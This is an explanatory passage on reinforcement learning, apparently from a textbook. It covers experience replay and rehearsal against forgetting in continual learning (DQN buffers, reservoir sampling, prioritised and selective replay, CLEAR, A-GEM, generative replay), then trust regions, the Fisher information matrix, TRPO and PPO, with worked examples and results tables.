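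Learning to walk from a single stream of experience is slow for a robot, so *An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning* (2026) first trains a policy in many parallel simulations and then adapts it on the robot with streaming updates. The simulations provide varied experience while the policy learns basic skills. After deployment, the robot has only its own experience, and the streaming updates have no term that protects what the policy learned in simulation.

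## Experience replay and rehearsal

A replay buffer stores an agent's past experience, so it can supply variety even from a single stream. Unlike parallel actors, it can also keep old situations in training after they stop occurring. The standard buffer does this badly because it discards old experience to make room for new.

### The buffer in a deep Q-network

The deep Q-network that Mnih and colleagues published in 2015 records each step of play as a transition, which consists of the state, the action, the reward and the next state. Training repeats this cycle:

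1. Choose an action, usually the one with the highest estimated value, and store the transition.
2. After every fourth action, pick 32 stored transitions at random, with equal chances for all.
3. Compute a target for each, $y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a'; \theta^-)$, where $\theta^-$ is the weights of the target network, the older copy that changes only every 10,000 updates.
4. Take one gradient step that moves $Q(s,a)$ towards $y$ for all 32.
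5. Once the buffer holds a million transitions, overwrite the oldest with each new one.

The last step makes this a first-in-first-out (FIFO) buffer. The random choice in step 2 breaks up the correlation between successive states. If an agent cycles through the five-room game and spends equally long in each room, more than 99% of random batches from a full buffer contain examples from all five rooms, whereas most batches of consecutive steps come from just one room.

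Parr's lecture slides *DQN and Atari Games* (2025) give the agent's scores on five games with and without the replay buffer and the target network.

| Game | Neither | Target network only | Replay only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 3 | 10 | 241 | 317 |
| Enduro | 29 | 142 | 831 | 1,006 |
| River Raid | 1,453 | 2,868 | 4,103 | 7,447 |
| Seaquest | 276 | 1,003 | 823 | 2,894 |
| Space Invaders | 302 | 373 | 826 | 1,089 |

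In Breakout, replay alone multiplied the score by about 80 and the target network alone by about 3. Replay helped more than the target network in every game except Seaquest, and using both always gave the highest score.

The scores don't show why replay helps. An agent without a buffer trains on correlated batches, sees each transition only once, and can't train on older data. Any of these could be the main reason it does worse. Since a buffer didn't improve the parallelised Q-network's final performance, much of replay's benefit in a single game probably comes from more varied batches.

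An algorithm can also use both replay and parallel copies. FastTD3, which Younggyo Seo and colleagues released in 2025 for controlling simulated humanoid robots, fills a replay buffer with data from many parallel simulations and trains on very large batches from it.

### Eight uses, then gone

How often does the network train on a given transition? If the buffer holds $N$ transitions, each one stays for $N$ steps. With an update every $k$ steps, that allows $N/k$ updates, and a batch of $B$ includes the transition $B/N$ times on average. The expected number of uses is

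$$\frac{N}{k} \times \frac{B}{N} = \frac{B}{k} = \frac{32}{4} = 8$$

The network uses each transition eight times on average whatever the buffer size, but a larger buffer spreads those uses over a longer time. Because sampling is random, about a tenth of transitions are used four times or fewer, and roughly one in 3,000 leaves the buffer unused.

In a replay buffer that holds a million transitions, a new one is first used after 125,000 steps on average, which can slow learning. In 2017, Shangtong Zhang and Richard Sutton proposed a simple fix, combined experience replay, which adds the newest transition to every batch. It sped up learning most clearly when the buffer was very large.

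The 2015 DQN agent's replay buffer discarded each transition after a million steps. That is about 18.5 hours of play at normal speed, since each step covers four frames of a game that runs at 60 frames a second. The agent trained for 50 million steps, so by the end its buffer held only the last 2% of its experience.

### Why replay needs off-policy learning

In a full buffer, half the transitions are more than 500,000 steps old, and the network has changed at least 125,000 times since the agent recorded them. Most of the stored actions therefore come from policies that the agent no longer follows.

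Q-learning is off-policy, so it can learn from transitions collected under earlier policies. The reward and next state depend on the environment and the action, not on why the agent chose that action. As long as the environment's rules stay the same, a transition from a bad early policy is as valid as a new one.

A policy-gradient method such as A3C can't use old transitions this way, because its update is an average over the actions the current policy takes. Suppose an agent used to turn left at some junction 90% of the time and now does so 10% of the time. Its buffer contains nine times as many left turns as the current policy would produce, and an update that ignored this would improve the wrong policy. Multiplying each left turn's contribution by $0.1/0.9$ corrects the imbalance. For a sequence of actions, the correction is the product of the ratios, which quickly becomes tiny for most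 sequences and huge for a few. The estimate then depends on a handful of sequences and is very noisy.

Q-learning doesn't correct for the mix of states in the replay buffer. The network fits best in the states that appear there most often, and these may not be the states the current policy visits. Off-policy data, bootstrapping and a function approximator such as a neural network are each harmless alone, but together they can make value estimates grow without limit. This combination is called the deadly triad. Hado van Hasselt and colleagues tested it in 2018 and found that unlimited growth was rare in deep Q-networks. More often, the values grew far too large early in training and later recovered.

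### The same operation for a different purpose

If a Q-learning agent moves from one game to another and still has transitions from the first game in its buffer, replaying them is rehearsal in the continual-learning sense. Replay and rehearsal differ in other respects.

One difference between rehearsal and experience replay is in the training targets. When Ratcliff and Robins rehearsed old items, the correct answers stayed the same, so rehearsal kept the network close to them. A deep Q-network stores no correct answers and computes a new target each time it replays an experience. This suits a single game, where the correct value of a state rises as the agent improves. But it also means that replay re-teaches an old skill from the network's current estimates, so the targets get worse if those estimates have deteriorated.

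The more important difference is which data the buffer keeps. Reinforcement learning researchers adopted replay to break up correlations and reuse experience, and recent experience is enough for both. Rehearsal is meant to retain old skills, so it needs old data. If an agent learns ten tasks for a million steps each, with a FIFO buffer of a million transitions, the buffer at the end of each task contains only transitions from that task.

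Reservoir sampling instead keeps a random sample of everything so far. The agent gives each new transition a random number and keeps the million transitions with the highest numbers. After $t$ steps, every transition the agent has ever seen has the same chance of being in the buffer $B$:

$$P(e \in B) = \min\left(1, \frac{|B|}{t}\right)$$

After ten million steps this chance is one in ten, so the buffer holds about 100,000 transitions from each task. The agent doesn't need to know when the task changes.

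But the reservoir underrepresents new experience. During the tenth task, it keeps only about one new transition in ten. With the same batch size and update schedule as before, the network trains on each transition from that task 0.4 times on average by the end of the task, compared with 4 times with a FIFO buffer. Most of the new transitions are never used. This gets worse as training continues, so methods that use a reservoir usually add a separate supply of fresh data.

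### Prioritised replay

Uniform sampling spends as much effort on transitions that the network already predicts well as on those it predicts badly. In 2015, Tom Schaul, John Quan, Ioannis Antonoglou and David Silver introduced prioritised replay, which picks transition $i$ with probability

$$P(i) = \frac{p_i^{\alpha}}{\sum_k p_k^{\alpha}}, \qquad p_i = |\delta_i| + \varepsilon$$

Here $\delta_i$ is the temporal-difference error from the last time the network trained on transition $i$, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that gives every transition some chance of being sampled. The exponent $\alpha$ sets how strongly sampling favors large errors, and $\alpha = 0$ gives uniform sampling. If four transitions have errors of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7, then with $\alpha = 0.6$ the last one gets 52% of the samples instead of 25%. To avoid biasing the estimates, the algorithm shrinks the updates from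 transitions that it samples more often than uniform sampling would.

Rainbow, one of the agents that got stuck in the Memento experiment, uses prioritised replay. In an appendix, Fedus and colleagues divide Montezuma's Revenge into five segments by score and plot which segments the agent trained on over time. Early in training, nearly all the samples came from the first segment, because the agent had found nothing else. Later the agent trained on all five together, then almost exclusively on the last, and then it oscillated between segments. Rehearsal is meant to shuffle the tasks, and this pattern is close to the opposite.

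The way the algorithm updates its priorities may contribute to the oscillation, because it recalculates a transition's error only when it samples that transition. If training on room five damages the predictions for room one, the stored errors for room one stay low, and the algorithm continues to sample that room's transitions rarely. When it eventually samples some of them, their errors are large and their priorities jump.

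Uniform sampling doesn't remove the problem. Fedus and colleagues point out that an agent may spend a long time at the frontier of what it has learned and fill the buffer with experience from there, even without priorities. They did not measure how much of the interference comes from prioritisation, which would require comparing interference with and without it. Their plots show only that, in one game, the training data shifted in the way that causes forgetting.

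### Choosing what to keep

Prioritised replay decides which stored transitions to use. Isele and Cosgun (2018), in *Selective Experience Replay for Lifelong Learning*, asked instead which ones to store. They give an agent two memories: a small FIFO buffer, so that it trains on all incoming experience, and a long-term memory that keeps only the transitions that rank highest by some rule. They tried four rules:

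- Surprise keeps the transitions with the largest temporal-difference errors.
- Reward keeps those with the largest future rewards, positive or negative.
- Distribution matching keeps a random sample of everything, using reservoir sampling.
- Coverage keeps transitions from as many different parts of the state space as possible, by discarding those with the most close neighbours in memory.

Their main test was a simulated car that had to decide when to go or wait at junctions without traffic signals. The network learned five kinds of junction in turn, with 10,000 training experiences for each. With an unlimited buffer, it hardly forgot anything and did better than networks that each learned only one junction. With a FIFO buffer of 1,000 experiences, it forgot earlier junctions. For example, training on a six-lane crossing made it worse at turning and at crossing single lanes.

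Distribution matching and coverage prevented the forgetting and performed almost as well as the unlimited buffer. Surprise and reward, the selection rules with the most support from research on animals, did not prevent it. Isele and Cosgun give a convincing explanation of why surprise failed: a large error marks something the network has not learned, and a memory meant to protect existing skills should contain what the network has learned. This is also a reason to expect prioritised replay, which favours large errors, to protect poorly against forgetting. Storing only rewarding moments leaves out the steps that led to them.

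Distribution matching was also the best rule in a grid of four rooms and in a task where a network learned handwritten digits two at a time. But it gives each task space in proportion to the time spent on it, so a reservoir is the wrong choice when a rare situation matters a great deal. When the car trained on right turns for 2,000 steps and then on the six-lane crossing for 25,000, coverage preserved the right turn better. A random sample of 1,000 transitions from that history would contain only about 74 from the right turn.

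A limited FIFO buffer can also cause problems within a single task. Isele and Cosgun cite work by Tim de Bruin and colleagues, who found that once an agent succeeds consistently, the buffer fills with nearly identical transitions. Learning can then become unstable because no examples of mistakes remain.

A FIFO buffer combined with a reservoir covers an agent's very recent past and its whole lifetime, but gives little weight to the timescales in between. Kaplanis, Clopath and Shanahan (2020), in *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Multi-Timescale Replay*, cover those timescales with a chain of FIFO buffers. New transitions enter the first buffer. When a transition drops out of a buffer, it moves to the next one with a fixed probability, and otherwise goes to an overflow store that shrinks to nothing as the chain fills up.

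Suppose there are ten buffers of 100,000 transitions each, and a transition leaving one buffer has a one-half chance of entering the next. The first buffer covers the latest 100,000 steps. The second receives half as many transitions, so it covers the 200,000 steps before that. The third covers 400,000, and the tenth about 51 million. The chance that a transition is still in memory is roughly inversely proportional to its age. Kaplanis and colleagues chose this partly because human memory seems to follow a similar law, with fast forgetting at first and slower forgetting later.

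They tested the chain on a simulated ant and a simulated two-legged runner, both controlled by SAC, while the strength of gravity changed. In a preliminary check, one network learned the whole range of gravity settings when they were mixed together, so a lack of capacity would not explain any failure in the main tests.

| Gravity during training | What happened |
|---|---|
| Constant | The FIFO buffer and the chain performed equally well |
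| Rising slowly, never repeating | FIFO did best or equal best at the current gravity, but on the runner it was the worst across all five gravity levels in the test |
| Rising and falling repeatedly | Differences were small; the chain was best for the ant |

Kaplanis and colleagues report that when gravity rose steadily, the FIFO agent came last for the ant as well, while the chain and a plain reservoir tied for first. When gravity was constant, older data neither helped nor slowed the agent. These averages come from only three runs per agent, so the small differences under fluctuating gravity don't mean much. But the arithmetic of the buffers does predict the gap between performing well now and performing well across all settings.

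Kaplanis and colleagues also tried treating each buffer in the chain as a separate environment and penalising the policy for relying on anything that worked in only some of them. This helped the runner but not the ant when gravity changed, and slowed learning when gravity was constant.

Two years before, the same team had built several timescales into the network itself. In *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Complex Synapses*, each weight is linked to hidden variables that change more slowly and pull it back towards its earlier values. This reduced forgetting across two simple tasks. Within a single task, it also reduced the agent's need for a replay buffer, so the hidden variables and the buffer can partly replace each other.

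### CLEAR

CLEAR (Continual Learning with Experience And Replay) made the strongest case for replay as a continual-learning tool. In *Experience Replay for Continual Learning*, Rolnick, Ahuja and colleagues (2018) say that researchers had largely overlooked replay as a defence against forgetting in deep reinforcement learning and had concentrated on protecting weights.

CLEAR builds on IMPALA, but each actor also stores part of a reservoir of past experience. For every new sequence of steps an actor plays, it picks an old sequence from its part of the reservoir and sends both to the learner, so each training batch is normally half new and half old. The new data provides plasticity and the old data provides stability. The algorithm needs no task labels or boundaries.

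Since this is an actor-critic method, the old half needs an off-policy correction. CLEAR takes over IMPALA's, called V-trace, and applies it to data that may be hundreds of millions of frames old. The critic's target at step $s$ is

$$v_s = V_s + \sum_{t=s}^{s+n-1} \gamma^{t-s} \Big(\prod_{i=s}^{t-1} c_i\Big) \rho_t \big(r_t + \gamma V_{t+1} - V_t\big)$$

where $V_t$ is the critic's estimate at step $t$. Both $c_i$ and $\rho_t$ are IMPALA's capped ratio of action probabilities, $\pi(a \mid s)/\mu(a \mid s)$, where $\pi$ is the current policy and $\mu$ the one that took the recorded action.

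If the current policy gives every recorded action half its old probability, V-trace weights the error at the first step by 0.5 and the error at the fifth by only $0.5^5$, or about 3%. This makes old data safe to learn from by giving less weight to actions the current policy is less likely to take. But an agent learns little from its old data when its behaviour has changed a lot, which is also when it needs those data most.

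CLEAR counters this with behavioural cloning, which means training the network to imitate a policy, in this case its own from the past. Alongside each transition, the buffer stores the action probabilities and the value estimate that the network produced at the time. On the old half of the batch, the learner adds two penalties:

$$L_{\text{clone}} = 0.01 \sum_a \mu(a \mid s) \log \frac{\mu(a \mid s)}{\pi(a \mid s)} + 0.005 \,\big(V_{\text{now}}(s) - V_{\text{then}}(s)\big)^2$$

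The first sum is the KL divergence from the old policy to the new, which measures how far the new probabilities have moved. If the old policy chose between two actions equally and the new policy gives one of them a probability of one in a million, the divergence is 6.2, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. In this example, the divergence from the new policy to the old would be 0.69 and could never exceed that. CLEAR's version therefore heavily penalizes abandoning an action completely.

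Cloning supports the correction by keeping the policy near its old behaviour, which keeps the ratios near one. It also brings replay closer to what Robins meant by rehearsal, since the stored outputs are fixed targets for the network to reproduce. CLEAR compares the network's outputs with those from the time of the original experience, so it can preserve a skill learned long ago, whereas CHAIN compares them only with those from one update earlier.

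### How well CLEAR retains skills

Rolnick and colleagues trained agents on three tasks in DeepMind Lab, a set of 3D environments, one at a time in a repeating cycle. To find out whether the tasks were compatible, they also trained a separate network on each task and a single network on all three simultaneously. The table gives the average reward over all of training, which reflects both learning and forgetting.

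| Training | Exploring for objects | Collecting in rooms | Keys and doors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate networks | 29.2 | 8.8 | 19.9 |
| All tasks simultaneously | 32.4 | 8.8 | 20.6 |
| In sequence, no replay | 18.0 | 5.0 | 10.9 |
| CLEAR | 31.4 | 8.0 | 18.1 |
| CLEAR without cloning | 28.7 | 7.8 | 16.6 |
| CLEAR with old data only | 31.1 | 7.5 | 13.4 |

One network trained on all three tasks together did as well as three separate networks, so the order of the data caused the drop to little more than half the reward in sequential training. CLEAR recovered most of the loss, reaching 88% to 97% of the scores from simultaneous training. Most of that recovery came from replay, and cloning added a further 3% to 10%.

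The last row of the table shows why fresh data are necessary. Training only on the reservoir preserved old skills but reduced reward on the keys task by about a quarter. Rolnick and colleagues also inserted a fourth task at different points in the cycle. An agent trained on half fresh data learned the new task equally well whenever it appeared, but one trained only on the reservoir did worse the later the task came, because a late task takes up less of the reservoir.

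By default, the reservoir could hold half of all the frames in training. A continual learner's memory is supposed to be much smaller than its past experience, so the researchers also tried smaller reservoirs. In a run of 900 million frames, a reservoir of 50 million did as well as one of 450 million. With 5 million, the agent forgot slightly more, perhaps because it overfitted to the few examples it had, but its average reward hardly changed.

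Finally, they compared CLEAR on a sequence of six Atari games with EWC and with Progress and Compress, two methods that protect weights. Progress and Compress, which Jonathan Schwarz and colleagues published in 2018, learns each game in one network and then transfers the skill to a second, which a form of EWC protects. Both methods require a signal when the game changes. Here, CLEAR trained on three parts new data to one part old.

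| Game | No protection | EWC | Progress and Compress | CLEAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space Invaders | 346 | 549 | 455 | 427 |
| Krull | 5,512 | 5,353 | 7,025 | 8,845 |
| Beam Rider | 953 | 433 | 743 | 585 |
| Hero | 2,737 | 4,499 | 3,433 | 8,106 |
| Star Gunner | 1,065 | 704 | 1,262 | 992 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 754 | 640 | 925 | 1,223 |

CLEAR outperformed EWC in five of the six games. It outperformed Progress and Compress in only three, but its wins were larger than its losses, especially in Hero. Rolnick and colleagues describe CLEAR as slightly better than Progress and Compress, which seems fair.

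The unprotected agent looks surprisingly strong here, beating EWC in four games and CLEAR in two, because these scores also average the reward over all of training and the agent relearns a game quickly when it returns. If old tasks return soon, forgetting lowers the score only a little, and preventing it may lower the score more by making the agent slower to learn. The methods might rank differently if they were scored after the final game, with no time to relearn.

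CLEAR stored a large amount of old experience, while the weight-protecting methods stored none but, unlike CLEAR, needed to know when the task changed. Rolnick and colleagues recommend CLEAR as the first choice where memory is plentiful, but accept that protecting weights may suit an agent that can't store past experience.

### Stored data as a constraint

Old examples don't have to be training data. Gradient episodic memory (GEM), which David Lopez-Paz and Marc'Aurelio Ranzato introduced in 2017, uses them to check each update. If a step on the new data would raise the loss on stored examples, GEM changes the direction of the step so that it does not. Its cheaper successor, A-GEM, makes a single comparison with the average gradient $m$ of a batch of stored examples. Whenever the new gradient $g$ conflicts with it, meaning $g \cdot m < 0$, the method replaces $g$ by

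$$g' = g - \frac{g \cdot m}{m \cdot m}\, m$$

In the two-weight model from the introduction, suppose the weights are $(1.2, 1)$ and the network is learning example B, with input $(1,0)$ and target 3. Example A, with input $(1,1)$ and target 2, is in the memory. The gradient on B is $(-1.8, 0)$ and the gradient on A is $(0.2, 0.2)$. They conflict, so the formula replaces the gradient on B with $(-0.9, 0.9)$. With a learning rate of 0.1, an ordinary step would raise the output on A from 2.2 to 2.38. The corrected step moves the weights to $(1.29, 0.91)$, which improves the output on B and leaves the output on A at 2.2. Repeating the corrected step leads to $(3, -0.8)$, close to the weights $(3, -1)$ that fit both examples exactly.

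*A Study of Continual Learning Methods for Q-Learning* (Bagus and Gepperth, 2022) tested GEM, A-GEM and NSR+ on a simulated robot that follows a line on the floor. NSR+ is a rehearsal method that stores the examples the network handles worst. The robot trained for 50,000 steps each on a straight track, a track with left curves and a track with curves both ways. The test scores summed across the tracks were 615 for GEM, 360 for A-GEM and 617 for NSR+. Ordinary experience replay scored −369, even with a buffer ten times larger. Bagus and Gepperth attribute this to the time it takes for a new track to make up a significant part of the buffer.

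Data from earlier tracks in the buffer can't be the whole reason replay did worse, because replay was already far behind on the first track, when the buffer held no such data. The continual-learning methods also made three updates per step, each on a single sample, while ordinary replay made one on a batch. Each policy was tested only on the track it had just learned, so the study is better evidence that the continual-learning methods learn a new track quickly than that they remember an old one.

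### Generated experience

An agent with too little memory for a buffer might instead learn to generate its old experience. Robins proposed an early form of this, called pseudorehearsal, in a 1995 paper. His method feeds random inputs to the network before it learns anything new, records the outputs, and mixes these input-output pairs into the new training data. The pairs are not real memories, but training on them helps preserve the function the network has already learned.

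Random noise does not resemble video game frames, so a large network's outputs on noise give little information about how it treats real images. In 2017, Hanul Shin and colleagues introduced deep generative replay, which trains a second network to generate realistic images of past tasks. Craig Atkinson and colleagues at Otago, including Robins, soon applied the idea to reinforcement learning. Their system learns each Atari game with an ordinary deep Q-network and buffer, then transfers the skill to a long-term network. During the transfer, a generator produces screens from earlier games, and the long-term network is trained to give the same values for them as before, to preserve its skill at those games. The system learned three games in sequence and stayed above human level on all of them, without storing data from earlier games.

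The memory generative replay needs does not grow with the number of tasks, but the generator takes a lot of compute to train and can also forget. It learns new tasks while rehearsing its own earlier output, so its flaws can build up. In experiments on StarCraft II, Zachary Daniels and colleagues (2022) found that adding a small buffer of real, randomly chosen experience made generative replay much more stable.

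When a generator produces a trajectory one step at a time, each small error becomes the input for the next step. *A Survey of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes T-DGR, a newer method by William Yue, Bo Liu and Peter Stone that avoids this by generating the sample for any given time step directly. T-DGR learns from demonstrations, so its results show that generated trajectories can preserve a policy, but not that an agent can keep improving by trial and error with them.

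World models offer another way to generate experience. A world model is a network that predicts what will happen after each action, and an agent such as DreamerV3 improves its policy on imagined play inside it. DreamerV3 trains its world model from a FIFO buffer, so the model can forget. *Augmenting Replay In World Models For Continual Reinforcement Learning* replaces most of this memory with a reservoir, in an algorithm called WMAR. With buffers of equal size, WMAR forgot much less than DreamerV3 across a sequence of unrelated Atari games, but was only slightly better on games that resemble each other. Reservoirs suit world models because old actions don't bias a prediction of what an action does, although the model does go wrong if the world changes.

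### When old experience misleads

Off-policy corrections account for changes in the agent's behaviour but not for changes in the environment, because the reward and next state in a stored transition reflect how the environment worked when the transition was collected.

Suppose opening a certain door earns a reward of 1 for ten million steps and nothing afterward, and the agent opens it equally often throughout. The network's estimate of the door's value settles at the fraction of stored door transitions that come from before the change. With a FIFO buffer of a million transitions, the estimate is 0.75 at 250,000 steps after the change and zero at a million. A reservoir retains more of the old transitions, which helps preserve old skills but also keeps the outdated estimate high, at 0.91 after a million steps and 0.5 after ten million.

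The value of keeping old data depends on whether the old rules will return and whether the agent can tell which rules are in force. If a light above the door shows when the door gives a reward, the network can learn both cases, and a reservoir will help it remember the case that is currently absent. Without the light, the same input has two correct answers, and training on both gives a compromise that is wrong in each case. In the gravity experiments of Kaplanis and colleagues, a single policy could handle every setting, so older data did little harm.

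CLEAR is exposed to this problem because it replays old rewards and also keeps the policy close to its old choices. Rolnick and colleagues acknowledge that if the available actions changed during training, fitting the old behaviour could be harmful, and that agents may need ways to forget selectively. Bagus and Gepperth avoided contradictions by designing their tracks so that the correct value of an action never changed from one track to another. They regard conflicting data as an unsolved problem for most continual-learning methods, which assume that old knowledge is worth preserving.

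Replaying old data can cause problems even if the environment's rules have not changed. In 2023, Tiantian Zhang and colleagues described two ways replay can fail for an agent that keeps all its past data. First, tasks the agent has mastered have high rewards, so their large values can dominate training while a new task still earns almost nothing. Second, the agent trains on old tasks offline, using only stored data, so it cannot try an action it has come to overvalue and learn that it is bad. Their method, RECALL, rescales the targets for each task and trains the network to imitate its earlier policy on old tasks.

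For changes that affect only part of the world, Ali Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues designed a buffer with local forgetting. Whenever the agent stores a new transition, the buffer deletes older ones from nearby states and keeps everything else. In the example of the door, a few visits after the change would remove the old rewards while keeping the transitions from other rooms. The method needs a reliable measure of which states are close to each other, which can be hard to find. Isele and Cosgun attribute their coverage rule's poor results on handwritten digits to this difficulty.

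## Trust regions and the Fisher information matrix

Parallel actors and replay buffers change the data that an agent trains on, whereas trust regions limit how far a single update can move the policy.

An on-policy agent that takes too large a step collects its next batch with the damaged policy. If one bad update in the five-room game cuts the chance of passing each room from 0.95 to 0.5, the agent reaches room five in 6% of attempts instead of 81%, so it has much less data for relearning that room.

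A small learning rate is poor protection against this because it limits how much the weights change, and the same weight change can barely affect one policy but greatly alter another.

### The improvement bound

Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, worked out how far a policy can move before the agent risks getting worse. They started from a result by Sham Kakade and John Langford. When an agent switches from policy $\pi$ to $\tilde\pi$, its expected return $J$ changes by the total advantage of the new actions, summed over the states that the new policy visits. The agent can estimate the advantages from old data, but it can't know the new visits until it has tried the new policy. TRPO therefore uses the old policy's visits:

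$$L_\pi(\tilde\pi) = J(\pi) + \sum_s \rho_\pi(s) \sum_a \tilde\pi(a \mid s)\, A_\pi(s,a)$$

Here $\rho_\pi(s)$ is the discounted number of visits to state $s$ under the old policy, and $A_\pi(s,a)$ is the advantage of action $a$. For very small changes, $L$ and $J$ agree. They drift apart as the change grows, because $L$ accounts for the first time the two policies act differently but not for any later differences. Schulman and colleagues proved that the gap has a limit:

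$$J(\tilde\pi) \ge L_\pi(\tilde\pi) - C \max_s \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s) \,\|\, \tilde\pi(\cdot \mid s)\big), \qquad C = \frac{4 \gamma A_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $A_{\max}$ is the largest advantage, positive or negative. If the policy doesn't change, the right-hand side equals $J(\pi)$. An agent that chooses the policy with the highest right-hand side therefore never gets worse, as long as its advantages are exact.

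The guarantee is too conservative to use. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a maximum advantage of 1, $C$ is 39,600. A KL divergence of 0.01 would subtract 396 from the right-hand side, while a policy change of that size can raise $L$ by at most 20. The bound can guarantee an improvement only for divergences below about 0.00003.

TRPO replaces the penalty with a fixed limit $\delta$, and the worst state with an average over states:

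$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)}\, A(s,a)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_s\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{old}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)\big] \le \delta$$

The ratio of the new policy's action probability to the old policy's converts an average over the old policy's actions into one over the new policy's. TRPO limits the average KL divergence between the two policies to $\delta$, which Schulman and colleagues set to 0.01 in every experiment. Limiting the divergence at the worst state would impose a separate constraint for each state, and they could test this version only on a small pole-balancing problem, where it learned somewhat more slowly. Using an average and a fixed limit gives up the proof that the policy never gets worse, although in practice TRPO still tended to improve steadily.

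### How the KL limit leads to the Fisher matrix

Let $\Delta\theta$ be the change in the weights. The KL divergence between the old policy and the new one is zero when $\Delta\theta = 0$. Its slope there is also zero, because the probabilities of all the actions always add up to 1:

$$-\sum_a \pi \,\nabla \log \pi = -\nabla \sum_a \pi = -\nabla 1 = 0$$

The first term that survives in an expansion around the old weights is quadratic:

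$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, \Delta\theta^\top F \,\Delta\theta, \qquad F = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla \log \pi \; \nabla \log \pi^\top\big]$$

$F$ is the Fisher information matrix, averaged over the states and actions of the old policy. For a small step, the gain in the objective is roughly $g^\top \Delta\theta$, where $g$ is its gradient. The step that gains the most within the limit is

$$\Delta\theta = \sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{g^\top F^{-1} g}}\; F^{-1} g$$

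The direction $F^{-1}g$ is Kakade's natural policy gradient. Compared with the ordinary gradient, it takes smaller steps in directions that change the policy a lot and larger ones in directions that hardly affect it. Cohen, Qiao and colleagues (2019) point out in *Diverse Exploration via Conjugate Policies for Policy Gradient Methods* that the ordinary gradient also depends on the scale of the parameters. Storing a parameter in units ten times larger makes the same learning rate move the policy 100 times as far, whereas the natural gradient step moves it equally far in either unit.

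Kakade's method multiplies this direction by a fixed step size, while TRPO recalculates the length at every update so that the step reaches the limit. Schulman and colleagues compared the two on pole balancing and three simulated robots. TRPO learned all four tasks, while Kakade's method, even with the best of several step sizes, did well only on the two easier ones and never learned to hop or walk forward.

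### A policy with one parameter

Take a policy with two actions and one parameter $\theta$, which chooses the first action with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. Its Fisher information is $p(1-p)$, so with $\delta = 0.01$ the largest step is

$$|\Delta\theta| = \sqrt{\frac{0.02}{p(1-p)}}$$

| Current $p$ | Fisher information | Largest step in $\theta$ | $p$ after a step up | $p$ after a step down |
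|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.47 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 1.42 | 0.998 | 0.96 |

At a probability of 0.99, $\theta$ may move five times as far as at 0.5, because the same change in $\theta$ affects the probabilities much less.

The matrix also helps an agent correct a mistake it is confident in. Suppose the second action is better by 1. The ordinary gradient is $-p(1-p)$, which is −0.25 at $p = 0.5$ but only −0.0099 at $p = 0.99$, so an agent that is nearly certain of the wrong action corrects itself very slowly. Dividing by the Fisher information gives −1 in both cases.

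The quadratic formula is only an approximation, however. At 0.99, the true KL divergence of the downward step is 0.017, well over the limit.

### Conjugate gradients and the line search

The policy that Schulman and colleagues trained on Atari games had 33,500 weights, so its Fisher matrix $F$ has more than a billion entries. TRPO avoids writing out the matrix by using the conjugate gradient algorithm, which solves $Fx = g$ using only products of $F$ with a vector. A neural-network library can compute these products directly. The algorithm starts from a guess, and at each step it checks the remaining error and moves in a direction that doesn't undo earlier progress.

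Schulman and colleagues found ten rounds of conjugate gradient sufficient. Each round needs a Fisher-vector product, which takes about as much computation as a gradient, so ten products on the full batch would take more than 90% of the total computation. They calculated the products on a tenth of the data instead, which reduced the computation for all ten to about that of one extra gradient.

TRPO then runs a line search. It tries the full step, measures the actual objective and KL divergence, and shrinks the step until the objective improves and the divergence is within the limit. In the one-parameter example, halving the downward step from 0.99 reduces its divergence from 0.017 to 0.003. Without the line search, the algorithm occasionally took a step that ruined the policy.

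### PPO

TRPO is complicated, and it doesn't work with dropout or with networks that share weights between the policy and the value function. In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) wanted similar reliability from ordinary gradient steps. They also wanted to train several times on each batch, which tends to produce destructively large updates if nothing limits how far the policy moves.

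Let $r$ be the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one. PPO's clipped objective is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min\big(r A,\; \mathrm{clip}(r,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A\big)\big]$$

where $\epsilon$ is usually 0.2 and the clip function cuts off any value outside the range. If an action had probability 0.5 and a positive advantage, training raises its probability until it reaches 0.6. Beyond that, the objective is flat and the action contributes no gradient. An action with a negative advantage stops contributing once its probability falls to 0.4. The minimum matters when an update moves a probability the wrong way. If a good action has dropped to 0.3, the objective keeps its full slope and pushes the probability back up.

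The other version of PPO subtracts $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the objective. After each round of training it doubles $\beta$ if the divergence is more than 1.5 times a target value, and halves $\beta$ if the divergence is less than the target divided by 1.5.

Schulman and colleagues compared these versions on seven simulated robot tasks, scaling the scores so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1.

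| Limit on the update | Score at its best setting |
|---|---|
| None | −0.39 |
| Fixed KL penalty | 0.72 |
| Adaptive KL penalty | 0.74 |
| Clipping | 0.82 |

Clipping limits the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one, while TRPO limits the KL divergence between the old and new policies. If a good action has a probability of 0.5, clipping with a range of 0.2 removes the incentive to raise it past 0.6, and a KL limit of 0.01 stops the increase at 0.57. If the action's probability is only 0.01, clipping stops at 0.012, while the KL limit allows about 0.031. TRPO can therefore restore a rarely chosen action faster.

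Clipping removes the incentive to move an action's probability past the threshold, but updates on other states can still push it past. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that PPO does not make an update mathematically safe, since it only discourages large changes to the probabilities of the actions in the batch.

### Whether PPO uses the Fisher matrix

TRPO and the natural policy gradient constrain learning with the Fisher matrix. PPO does not, although Lesort and colleagues described it that way. Its clipped objective contains neither a KL divergence nor a matrix, and near the old policy it is identical to the unclipped objective.

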